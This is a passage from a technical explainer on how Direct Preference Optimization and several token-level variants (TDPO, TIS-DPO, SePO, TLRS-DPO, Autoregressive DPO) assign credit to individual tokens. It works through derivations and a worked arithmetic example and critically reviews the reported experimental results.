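$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x)$$

Here $V^*(x)$ is the value of the prompt, which cancels in the DPO loss because it depends only on the prompt. Comparison with the reward formula in the original derivation shows that $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the intractable normaliser.

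### Why there is only one solution

Suppose we knew the exact preference probability for every pair of responses to a prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these probabilities determine the difference in score between any two responses. The optimal model depends only on those differences, so there is exactly one optimal distribution over finished responses. That distribution determines every next-token probability. For instance, the probability of "8" after a prefix is the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix followed by "8", divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix. Because the reference model is fixed, the log-ratios are uniquely determined too.

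This argument doesn't apply to a separate reward model, which can subtract 1 from the reward for "8" and add 1 to the reward for whatever token comes next without changing any response's total. A language model can't shift its log-ratios this way. With a $\beta$ of 1, it would have to multiply the probability of every token that could follow "8" by $e$, and those probabilities already add up to one.

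Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent when they differ only by shifts of this kind. Equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and the paper proves that every set of equivalent rewards includes one in the form of log-ratios. We therefore can't tell from the log-ratios when a judge awarded the points. The optimal model would be the same whether the judge rewarded the "8" as soon as it appeared or only at the end.

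The advantages also depend on the reference model. If it had given "8" a probability of 0.99, the advantage of that digit would be 0.01 instead of 0.37, though the digit is just as correct.

The paper also shows that any language model's next-token scores are optimal Q-values for some reward. This holds for bad models as well as good ones, so it isn't evidence that training found the right reward.

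Real datasets are also far from covering all pairs of responses. On a single pair, the loss depends only on the total margin. With a $\beta$ of 1, a margin of 1.5 could come from 0.37 on the "8" and −1.13 on the "6". It could equally come from leaving the probabilities of both digits unchanged and making "Mia", the first word of the rejected response's last sentence, about 4.5 times less likely. The lost probability could move to "She", so the probabilities would still sum to one.

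Other training pairs have to rule out the second solution. Responses with wrong digits lose on many prompts, while "Mia" appears in both preferred and rejected responses, and a network that shares its parameters across prompts may learn this pattern. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones. They leave open whether DPO gets closer than fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning.

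### Does DPO find the wrong tokens?

To test this, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. One post described a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, even though the second came after the first, while the other tokens kept similar values. In two other posts, the model identified "busted knee" and "iPhone" as errors.

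These examples are encouraging, but there are only three, and the errors are blatant. The paper does not report how often DPO finds an error, and it calls for larger studies.

They also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate prefixes at each step and extends the most probable ones. If log-ratios are advantages, searching for probable text under a DPO model amounts to searching for text with a high reward. Using five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. Beam search can also help models without preference training, so this result is weaker evidence for credit assignment than the coloured summaries.

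*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example less favorable to DPO, a pair of responses in which its token rewards were nearly uniform, although several wrong tokens, including a "13", scored lower. One pair is little evidence, and the work promotes a competing method. The theory also predicts some uniformity, since most tokens barely change a response's value.

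The ranking of tokens can also change a lot during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked a version of DPO that learns a credit for each token. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Log-ratios from early in a run may therefore be a poor guide to which tokens matter.

### One multiplier for the whole pair

Splitting DPO's gradient into tokens shows how it spreads the updates. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the chain rule gives

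$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)-\sum_{i=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)\right)\right]$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is outside both sums, so every token in the chosen response gets the same multiplier, and every token in the rejected response, including harmless ones such as "left", gets its negative. In the arithmetic pair, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 0.19, the multiplier is about 0.045.

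Equal multipliers don't produce equal changes, though. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw output score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The wrong "6" has a probability of 0.1, so its slope is 0.9. The "6" in the closing sentence is easy to predict, and if its probability is 0.98, its slope is only 0.02. DPO therefore has little effect on text that follows predictably from a mistake.

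However, the same slope makes DPO push hard against unusual wording in a rejected response, even when the wording is correct. If "Four pens at 3 dollars each" is a surprising way to begin, DPO pushes harder against its first word than against the wrong digit.

Uneven weighting is attractive because a minority of tokens can account for most of the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, used GPT-4 to assign token rewards in 1,000 samples from each of two datasets. In the UltraFeedback samples, about 36% of the tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the reward. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that treating a response as one action can lead a model to learn shortcuts from unimportant tokens.

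Most of the remedies keep one comparison per pair and change what goes into the margin. With a weight $w_i$ on each token, the margin becomes

$$m_w=\sum_{i=1}^{T_w}w^w_i\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}-\sum_{i=1}^{T_l}w^l_i\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}$$

Each token's multiplier is now $w_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_w)$. The weight $w_i$ varies by token, but $\sigma(-m_w)$ is still the same for every token in the pair. Giving each position its own version of that factor requires moving the sum outside the log-sigmoid.

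### TDPO: a divergence at every token

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) leaves the weights at one and adds a new term. Its method, TDPO, starts from the advantage a token would have if the reference model wrote everything after it. At each prefix, the trained model should maximise this advantage minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model.

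The solution contains a normaliser for every prefix, and once the two responses differ, their normalisers differ too. They no longer cancel between the responses, but they do cancel within each position, because all candidates for the next token share one. Subtracting the average over those candidates leaves

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big]$$

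In the pens example, with a $\beta$ of 1, the divergence is 0.23. Adding it to the log-ratios of 0.37 and −1.13 gives 0.6 and −0.9, which match the advantages in the table above.

Summing over both responses gives the first TDPO loss, in which $D(y)$ is the total of these divergences along a response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO_1}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m-\delta)\big],\qquad \delta=\beta D(y^l)-\beta D(y^w)$$

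Zeng and colleagues then noticed that this loss encourages the model to diverge from the reference model along the chosen response. Their second version blocks the gradient through $D(y^w)$ and multiplies $\delta$ by a constant $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF with Pythia-2.8B. Accuracy relative to the chosen responses was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the first version and 67.3% for the second. Entropy, a measure of how varied the generated text is, was 3.2, 4.7 and 4.9, in the same order. The first version, whose loss follows from the theory, made the text more varied but hardly more accurate. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the adjustments in the second version.

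### TIS-DPO and cDPO: weights from contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, use the weighted margin, and subtract a weighted version of TDPO's divergence term. To estimate the weights, they compare a model $\pi^+$ that leans towards good text with a model $\pi^-$ that leans towards bad text:

$$w_i=\exp\left(\mu\,\mathrm{clamp}\left(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\pi^-(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

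The clamp keeps the logarithm between −0.5 and 1.5. The constant $\mu$ is 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, so chosen tokens have weights between 0.61 and 4.48, and rejected tokens between 0.22 and 1.65. Tokens that $\pi^+$ favours get larger weights in a chosen response and smaller ones in a rejected response.

They used three methods to make the two models. The first gave a single model opposite instructions, such as to be harmless or harmful. The second fine-tuned one copy on the winning responses and another on the losing responses. The third ran DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped.

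For Mistral-7B trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, 81.2% of responses were classified as safe after DPO and 82.3% after TDPO. The figures for TIS-DPO were 80.1% with opposite instructions, 93.6% with fine-tuned copies and 98.7% with the two DPO runs, while helpfulness barely changed.

The last version gives better evidence than the coloured summaries that DPO assigns credit to individual tokens. It computes each token's weight from the difference between two DPO log-ratios for that token, and these weights improved the model that used them. In the same experiment with LLaMA2-7B, setting every weight to one cut the share of safe responses from 96.7% to 74.9%, while removing the divergence term cut it only to 95.3%.

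Random weights gave 21%, but the comparison is unfair because Liu and colleagues drew them from between −0.5 and 1.5, and a negative weight trains the model in the wrong direction. Some scores in their main results also repeat suspiciously. With LLaMA2-7B, for example, TDPO and the version with opposite instructions have identical scores on every measure except win rate. The small differences between methods may therefore be unreliable.

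The method in *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024), known as cDPO, applies a similar contrast to reasoning. It looks for critical tokens, which strongly affect whether a solution ends up correct, and uses them as token-level signals in preference training. The idea comes from contrastive decoding, which compares the probabilities that an expert model and an amateur model give each next token:

$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{expert}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{amateur}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

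In the pens problem, such a contrast should be clearly negative at the wrong "6" and close to zero at "Mia". The paper reports a significant improvement in reasoning.

### SePO: training on a selection of tokens

Yang and colleagues drop most tokens altogether. Their method, SePO, first trains a small "oracle" model with DPO and scores every token by the oracle's log-ratio. It keeps the highest-scoring 30% in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. With $S$ for the selected positions and $\gamma$ for a scaling constant, the loss is

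$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SePO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(y^w)-u(y^l)\big)\big],\qquad u(y)=\frac{\gamma}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

This loss has no reference model and averages over tokens, so it differs from DPO in more than the selection.

On Arena-Hard, a test of general instructions, LLaMA2-Chat-13B won 15.5% of comparisons after SePO and 13.5% after DPO. SimPO, which like SePO averages over tokens and needs no reference model, but trains on every token, reached 14.7%. Most of the improvement over DPO may therefore come from the change of loss rather than from selecting tokens. Experiments with different selection rates support this reading, because leaving out half of the tokens did no harm but helped little. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another instruction test, the 7-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% when trained on half of the tokens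 and about 14.7% when trained on more.

SePO was less successful on mathematics and code, where it beat every other method in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

In their experiments, the log-ratios were also unreliable when the oracle had too little training data. When it had trained on less than 40% of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs, training on the tokens it selected made TinyLLaMA-Chat worse than before. The threshold was 50% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 70% for the 13-billion-parameter model. They prove that an oracle trained on a random subset gives, on average, no higher rewards than one trained on all the data, but the proof assumes that the subset yields an unbiased estimate of the optimal policy. Even under that assumption, the proof doesn't guarantee that the tokens keep their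 order, and the selection uses only that order.

### TLRS-DPO: a penalty on rejected tokens

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, keep the DPO loss as it is and add a penalty. The method calculates each rejected token's log-ratio and converts it into a risk:

$$r_i=g\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}\right)$$

The function $g$ never returns a negative number. It can be ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. A token is risky when the model in training gives it a higher probability than the reference model does.

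The method then sets a threshold for each response, the median risk plus $\kappa$ times the median distance from that median. Suppose five tokens have risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.2 and the median distance is 0.1, so a $\kappa$ of 2 puts the threshold at 0.4 and selects only the last token. With $\Omega$ for the selected tokens, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TLRS}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}r_i\right]$$

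Both $\lambda$ and $\alpha_k$ increase during training, so that the model learns the overall preference before the penalty gets strong. The formula adds pressure against risky tokens, though Ji and Wan sometimes describe this as down-weighting them. The penalty is outside the log-sigmoid, so the pair's margin doesn't scale it down.

The word "risk" can mislead because TLRS-DPO uses it to guard against drift towards rejected text, not to find errors. In the pens example, the wrong "6" had a log-ratio of −1.61 after training, so with ReLU its risk is zero. SePO would select that digit because its log-ratio is low, while TLRS-DPO assigns risk to rejected tokens with high log-ratios.

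ReLU can also reduce the threshold to zero. This happens when training has made more than half of a rejected response's tokens less likely, because the median and the median distance are then both zero. The selection then includes every token. The penalty still acts only on tokens that have become more likely, but it acts on all of them instead of just the extreme ones. Softplus avoids this problem.

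Ji and Wan compared several methods, mainly on LLaMA-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and ran each experiment three times. The table gives percentages.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Safe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.8 | 51.2 | 76.2 | 58.3 |
| SePO | 68.5 | 57.3 | 80.5 | 62.1 |
| TIS-DPO | 70.2 | 59.9 | 82.9 | 63.4 |
| TLRS-DPO | 73.4 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 67.5 |

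Training took about 5% more GPU time than DPO. TIS-DPO leads DPO on safety by less than 7 points here, compared with 17.5 points for Mistral-7B in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the smaller lead when other researchers tested TIS-DPO is a reason for caution about all of these methods, and this comparison includes no independent test of TLRS-DPO.

When Ji and Wan swapped the labels on 20% of the training pairs, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.9% for TLRS-DPO, 5.4% for TIS-DPO and 8.7% for DPO. They attribute TLRS-DPO's smaller drop to restricting updates to high-risk tokens. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the TLRS-DPO loss still contains the whole DPO term, which updates every token, and on a swapped pair the penalty acts against the better response.

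*GAW-PO* (2026) instead reduces the penalty on rejected tokens. It gives each one a weight between 0 and 1, so no token gets a larger penalty than in DPO, and it lowers the weight where the penalty seems likely to interfere with preferred behaviour. This could reduce the penalty on a correct opening in a losing response, whereas TLRS-DPO would penalise that opening if it became more likely.

Ji and Wan also tested their method on a subset of GSM8K with parts removed one at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for DPO, 80.7% for the full method and 75.1% without token-level scoring, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on scoring individual tokens. DPO scored 14 points higher on this subset than on the full benchmark, although they call the subset representative.

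## Comparing two responses prefix by prefix

DPO adds up a pair's token log-ratios to get one margin, then applies the log-sigmoid once. Autoregressive DPO, by Oi and colleagues, applies the log-sigmoid at every position and then adds up the results, so each position gets its own update weight. Both methods train on two finished responses and one verdict per pair, but they make different assumptions about that verdict.

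### From prefix rewards to a loss

The derivation follows the same path as DPO's, with prefixes in place of finished responses.

It begins by enlarging the set of texts that can have a reward. In DPO this is the set of finished responses, $\mathcal{Y}$. Oi and colleagues add every beginning of every response, which gives the prefix closure:

$$\mathcal{Y}^*=\bigcup_{y\in\mathcal{Y}}\{\,y_{\le i}:0\le i\le T\,\}$$

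For example, the five-token text "20 − 12 = 8" contributes six prefixes: the empty text, "20", "20 −", and so on up to the full text.

Every prefix then gets a reward $r^*(x,y_{\le i})$, and the rewards of a response's prefixes add up to the reward of the response:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}r^*(x,y_{\le i})$$

Such a split always exists, because we can give the whole reward to the final prefix and zero to all the others.

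The third step builds a next-token distribution from these rewards:

$$p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)=\frac{1}{Z(x,y_{<i})}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)\,e^{r^*(x,y_{\le i})/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the rule Rashid and colleagues used to steer a frozen model with prefix scores. Multiplying these probabilities over all positions gives a distribution over responses that is autoregressive by construction, as Oi and colleagues wanted.

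The fourth step is the preference model. For each position, a Bradley–Terry term compares the chosen response's prefix with the rejected response's prefix of the same length, and the model multiplies these terms:

$$P(y^w\succ y^l\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}\sigma\big(r^*(x,y^w_{\le i})-r^*(x,y^l_{\le i})\big)$$

This is the prefix-wise Bradley–Terry model. The last step, as in DPO, solves the policy formula for the reward:

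$$r^*(x,y_{\le i})=\beta\log\frac{p(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)}+\beta\log Z(x,y_{<i})$$

The normaliser now depends on the prefix, and two different prefixes generally have different normalisers, so subtraction no longer removes them. Oi and colleagues instead pick, from all the rewards that lead to the same next-token distribution, the one for which every normaliser equals one. With that choice, and with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $p$, the negative log of the product becomes

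$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)}\right)\right]$$

The sum moves outside because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The new loss therefore comes entirely from multiplying one comparison per position. Summing the prefix rewards into a single comparison would give DPO again, as in *From r to Q*. Treating the whole response as a single unit also gives DPO's loss, because the product then has only one factor.

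### What the prefix reward measures

In the final loss, the "prefix reward" is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the last token, or of the last unit when the method compares longer units. The earlier text matters only as context for the probability of that token or unit, although the term suggests a score for everything written so far.

In the arithmetic problem about Mia's pens, both responses have a full stop right after the digit, where the two prefixes end in "20 − 12 = 8." and "20 − 12 = 6." A reader comparing these prefixes would choose the first because of the digit, but the loss at this position contains only the log-ratios of the two full stops. The log-ratios of the digits appear only in the loss one position earlier.

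Under the optimal model for RLHF, a token's log-ratio times $\beta$ is its advantage, which is how much the token changes the value of the text. So Autoregressive DPO compares how much the latest token in each response changes that response's value, even though the values themselves can be far apart. A response with a bad beginning could win a later comparison if its next token started to correct the mistake. The reward models that Rashid and colleagues trained on prefixes instead score the whole prefix.

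### Three positions, two losses

In this example, two three-token responses are compared, and the margins at the three positions are 2, −1 and 2, with $\beta$ already included. The first and third comparisons favour the chosen response, and the second favours the rejected one. The weight in the table is the number that multiplies $\beta$ in a token's update.

| | DPO | Autoregressive DPO |
|---|---|---|
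| Loss | 0.049 | 1.567 |
| Weight at position 1 (margin 2) | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Weight at position 2 (margin −1) | 0.047 | 0.731 |
| Weight at position 3 (margin 2) | 0.047 | 0.119 |

The total margin under DPO is 3, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(3)$ and every token has the weight $\sigma(-3)$. This weight is small because the two good positions more than make up for the bad one, so the pair has little further effect on training.

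Autoregressive DPO has the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sigma(-m_i)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^w_i\mid y^w_{<i},x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^l_i\mid y^l_{<i},x)\big)\right]$$

where $m_i$ is the margin at position $i$. The second position contributes 1.313 of the total loss of 1.567, and its weight is about 15 times as large as in DPO.

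That's an improvement if the second position holds the "8" and the "6", because the loss then puts the most weight on the mistake that decided the verdict, but not if it holds two harmless words whose difference didn't affect the verdict.

In methods that weight tokens inside a single log-sigmoid, such as the one in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), a large total margin shrinks the update at every token, even those with large weights. By contrast, Autoregressive DPO's weights depend only on how well each position is already separated, not on any estimate of which tokens matter.

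### The same first update

Every margin is usually zero at the start of training, so DPO's single factor and Autoregressive DPO's factor at each position are all 0.5. The two gradients are therefore identical at first and differ only later in training, even though the initial losses for a pair of 100-token responses are 0.69 for DPO and 69.3 for Autoregressive DPO.

Suppose training raises the margin evenly across 100 positions.

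| Margin at each position | Total margin | DPO weight | Autoregressive DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.498 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.475 |

By the third row, DPO has almost stopped learning from this pair, while Autoregressive DPO is still learning from it nearly as strongly as at the start. In line with this, Oi and colleagues observed a wider gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses with Autoregressive DPO than with DPO. The same $\beta$ therefore lets Autoregressive DPO move much further from the reference model, so an experiment that uses the same $\beta$ for both methods does not hold that movement constant.

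There is a good case for continuing to update on a pair after its total margin is large. DPO could reach that margin on the pens pair through the word "Mia" alone, and the digits would then receive almost no update from that pair. With Autoregressive DPO, the comparison between "8" and "6" keeps its weight of 0.5 until the margin between those digits changes.

The drawback is that harmless positions also keep their weight. For a fixed total margin, the prefix-wise loss is lowest when the margin is split equally across positions. With a total margin of 3 over three positions, the loss is 0.94 if each margin is 1, and 1.43 if one margin is 3 and the others are zero. In the pens pair, the theory of advantages puts the whole difference on the digit, but the loss would be lower if the model also separated tokens that had nothing to do with the error.

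### Winning at every position

Oi and colleagues do not give the calculations that follow, but these need nothing beyond the definitions of the two losses. Write $M$ for the sum of a pair's margins. For two positions, the prefix-wise loss is the logarithm of a product that can be multiplied out:

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-m_1})(1+e^{-m_2})\big]=\log\big[1+e^{-m_1}+e^{-m_2}+e^{-(m_1+m_2)}\big]$$

DPO's loss for the same pair is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, which keeps only the first and last terms in the bracket. The two missing terms are positive, so the prefix-wise loss is larger. The same expansion works for any number of positions:

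$$\prod_{i=1}^{T}(1+e^{-m_i})\;\ge\;1+\prod_{i=1}^{T}e^{-m_i}=1+e^{-M}$$

The prefix-wise loss is thus never below DPO's, and the two are equal only with a single position. If the prefix-wise loss is close to zero, so is DPO's, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the margins of 2, −1 and 2 illustrate.

Each term in the expansion stands for a pattern of verdicts. The 1 stands for the chosen response winning at both positions, $e^{-m_1}$ for the rejected response winning only at the first, and the last term for the rejected response winning at both. Dividing a term by the whole bracket gives the probability of its pattern.

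When both margins are zero, each of the four patterns has a probability of 0.25. Under the prefix-wise model, the chosen response therefore beats the rejected one with probability 0.25, and the rejected response beats the chosen one with the same probability. These probabilities add up to 0.5, but they should add up to 1 if judges always name a winner. The remaining 0.5 is the probability of a split decision, in which each response wins at one position, and preference datasets don't record split decisions.

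Now suppose we discard the split decisions and ask how often the chosen response wins when all positions agree:

$$\frac{\prod_i\sigma(m_i)}{\prod_i\sigma(m_i)+\prod_i\sigma(-m_i)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}=\sigma(M)$$

This is exactly DPO's preference probability. For margins of 2, −1 and 2, the chosen response wins all three comparisons with probability 0.209 and loses all three with probability 0.010. Dividing 0.209 by the sum of these two probabilities gives 0.953, which is $\sigma(3)$. The remaining 0.781 is the probability that each response wins at least one comparison.

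The relation between the losses follows directly:

$$\text{prefix-wise loss}=\text{DPO loss}-\log P(\text{all positions agree})$$

In the example, 0.0486 plus 1.5185 gives 1.5671. The extra term penalizes disagreement between positions. It has no gradient when every margin is zero, so the two methods start with the same update.

So Autoregressive DPO adds to DPO the strong assumption that the chosen response won at every position. But the original label only means that someone read two complete solutions and preferred one. The method copies this label to each position, where it can be wrong, just as it could when Rashid and colleagues copied labels to train a reward model.

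Oi and colleagues acknowledge that it's unrealistic to ask people to judge unfinished responses. They argue that DPO avoids this problem because it needs no separate reward model, and so no extra labels to train one. DPO does remove the need to fit prefix rewards to human judgements, but it provides no information about which prefix a person would have preferred.

DPO already penalises harmless tokens in rejected responses, which is the problem that motivates *GAW-PO*. Autoregressive DPO also makes each of these tokens the rejected option in its own comparison.

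For example, suppose the reference model gives each of the two full stops after the digits a probability of 0.98, and $\beta$ is 1. For the model to predict a 90% chance that the chosen side wins at this position, the full stop after "8" must be nine times as likely as the one after "6". A probability can't exceed one, so the probability of the full stop after "6" would have to fall from 0.98 to 0.11 or less. Ending the sentence there isn't wrong, and the pair doesn't show what the model should write instead. In practice the probability would fall slowly at first, because updates have little effect on a token that is almost certain.

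The assumption also affects how confident the model becomes. Suppose judges compare the two pens solutions 100 times and the correct one wins 82 times. DPO's average loss is lowest when the total margin is 1.5, because $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82. The prefix-wise loss applies the 82-to-18 record to every position, so the loss at each position is lowest at a margin of 1.5. If ten positions can each reach that margin independently, the total would be 15. Treated as the margin between whole responses, that total gives the incorrect solution about one chance in three million of winning, although it won 18 of the 100 comparisons.

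A real model's margins can't vary so freely, because its probabilities have to sum to one after every prefix and an update to one token affects others. The loss still pushes the margins in this direction, so minimising it on whole-response verdicts doesn't generally recover the model that is optimal under RLHF. Oi and colleagues prove that prefix rewards can represent the RLHF solution, but not that minimising the prefix-wise loss on such verdicts will find the right rewards.

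*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same preference model. Its method, TBPO, also multiplies one Bradley–Terry term per position, with a correction for the difference between the two prefixes. The product of the first $t$ terms is the model's probability that the chosen response's first $t$ tokens beat the rejected response's first $t$ tokens.

This product can only shrink as $t$ grows. If the chosen response has a 90% chance of winning at each position, its calculated chance of being ahead is 35% after ten tokens and 12% after twenty. These numbers make sense only as the probability of winning every comparison so far, since ten favourable comparisons in a row should make a response more likely to win overall.

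Nguyen and colleagues deny that they merely copy the label to each token. They say that the verdict on the finished responses induces a series of local comparisons, each of which depends on its own prefix. The scores do depend on the prefixes, but the one verdict still sets the direction of every comparison, and in that respect the label is copied. Nguyen and colleagues also describe the approach as a surrogate, a convenient substitute for the preference they actually observe, and warn that a naive version could favour choices that look good locally but turn out badly. Both methods seem better described as surrogates than as literal models of how people judge text.

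### Which tokens meet

DPO doesn't need to pair tokens across the two responses, because it sums over tokens inside the log-sigmoid, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. With the sum outside the log-sigmoid, the loss depends on which tokens are paired. Oi and colleagues pair the $i$-th token of one response with the $i$-th token of the other.

In the original pens pair this works well, because the responses are identical up to the digits. Now suppose the rejected response begins "So 4 pens at 3 dollars each cost 12 dollars." If every word, number and symbol is a token, this sentence has eleven tokens, one more than "The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars." All the later tokens shift by one place:

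| Position | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 | − |
| 14 | = | 12 |
| 15 | 8 | = |
| 16 | . | 6 |

The correct digit now meets an equals sign, and the wrong digit meets a full stop. No comparison contains both answers.

A bad match does limited damage, because the loss still pushes every chosen token up and every rejected token down. The match changes only how hard it pushes. If the full stop in the chosen response already has a log-ratio that contributes 2 to the margin, and the "6" hasn't moved, the weight on the "6" is 0.12. If its partner hadn't moved either, the weight would be 0.5. So one extra word at the beginning can change how much the model learns from the error. These accidents make no difference at the first update, but they matter more as margins grow.

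Responses also differ in length. Oi and colleagues set the number of terms by the longer response and pad the shorter one with end-of-text tokens, so the longer response's surplus tokens are compared with padding. If the padding has a log-ratio of zero, a surplus chosen token must become more likely than under the reference model, and a surplus rejected token less likely. The terms for these tokens therefore score each token against a fixed threshold instead of comparing the two responses.

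大井, 鵜飼 and colleagues acknowledge in *自己回帰性を組み込んだ直接選好最適化* (2026), a Japanese conference paper on the same method, that matching padding with real text may be undesirable. Cutting both responses into the same number of parts avoids this. But it still pairs the parts by position, so the second quarter of one solution can be a calculation while the second quarter of the other restates the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues stop comparing at the end of the shorter response. This avoids padding, but the rest of the longer response has no effect on the loss. If the chosen answer is 80 tokens long and the rejected answer is correct for 80 tokens before adding a false claim, the false claim has no effect on training. They also average the terms over positions instead of summing them, so a pair of long responses counts about as much as a pair of short ones. In Autoregressive DPO, by contrast, a pair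 with 200 positions has ten times as many terms as a pair with 20.

When two responses begin identically, the shared tokens cancel and contribute no gradient, as in DPO, but each one now has its own comparison, with a margin that is always zero. The original pens pair has 14 such tokens before the digits, and they add $14\times\log 2$, about 9.7, to the loss, which training cannot remove.

This doesn't harm learning, but it is a problem for the theory. The chosen response can't win at these positions because it is compared with itself. The model can assign a probability of at most 0.5 at each one, so the probability it assigns to the recorded verdict never exceeds 1 in 16,384. The raw loss is also a poor measure of progress, because pairs with more shared text have a higher minimum loss.

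Oi and colleagues tracked where the margins fell within responses while training Llama-3-8B on mathematics. Early in training, the margins were concentrated in the middle and later parts. They then moved towards earlier parts, but by the end of training they were sharply concentrated in the final portion. So the model did not spread its margin evenly, even though the loss alone would favour an even spread.

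They take this as evidence that the method learns which prefixes matter, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Correct and incorrect solutions to a math problem often begin similarly, but they have to differ in the final portion, which contains the answer. DPO might well produce the same pattern, but the analysis covers only Autoregressive DPO.

### A system in which every prefix has to win

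The prefix-wise requirement is realistic for some recommendation systems, where the right prefix must rank above competing prefixes at every step. In generative recommendation, each item in a catalogue has a short code of several tokens, and a model generates the code of the item that a user is likely to want next. The system usually finds candidates by beam search, which keeps the $K$ most probable prefixes at each step.

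Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *APAO*, point out that ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for beam search. Suppose the beam holds 20 prefixes and the right item would come third if the system scored every complete code. If the item's first token ranks 21st, the search drops the item, however good its later tokens are. The item survives only if its prefix is in the top $K$ at every step. Success is again a product over positions, but here the product describes how the search works.

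Their loss also differs from Autoregressive DPO's in what it scores. For a prefix of $m$ tokens, the score is the log-probability of the whole prefix:

$$S_m=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Yu and colleagues compare the right item with items drawn at random from the catalogue, all cut to the same length. With $S_m^+$ for the right item and $S_m^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th random one, the pairwise loss is

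$$\mathcal{L}_m=-\log\frac{e^{S_m^+}}{e^{S_m^+}+\sum_j e^{S_m^{(j)}}}$$

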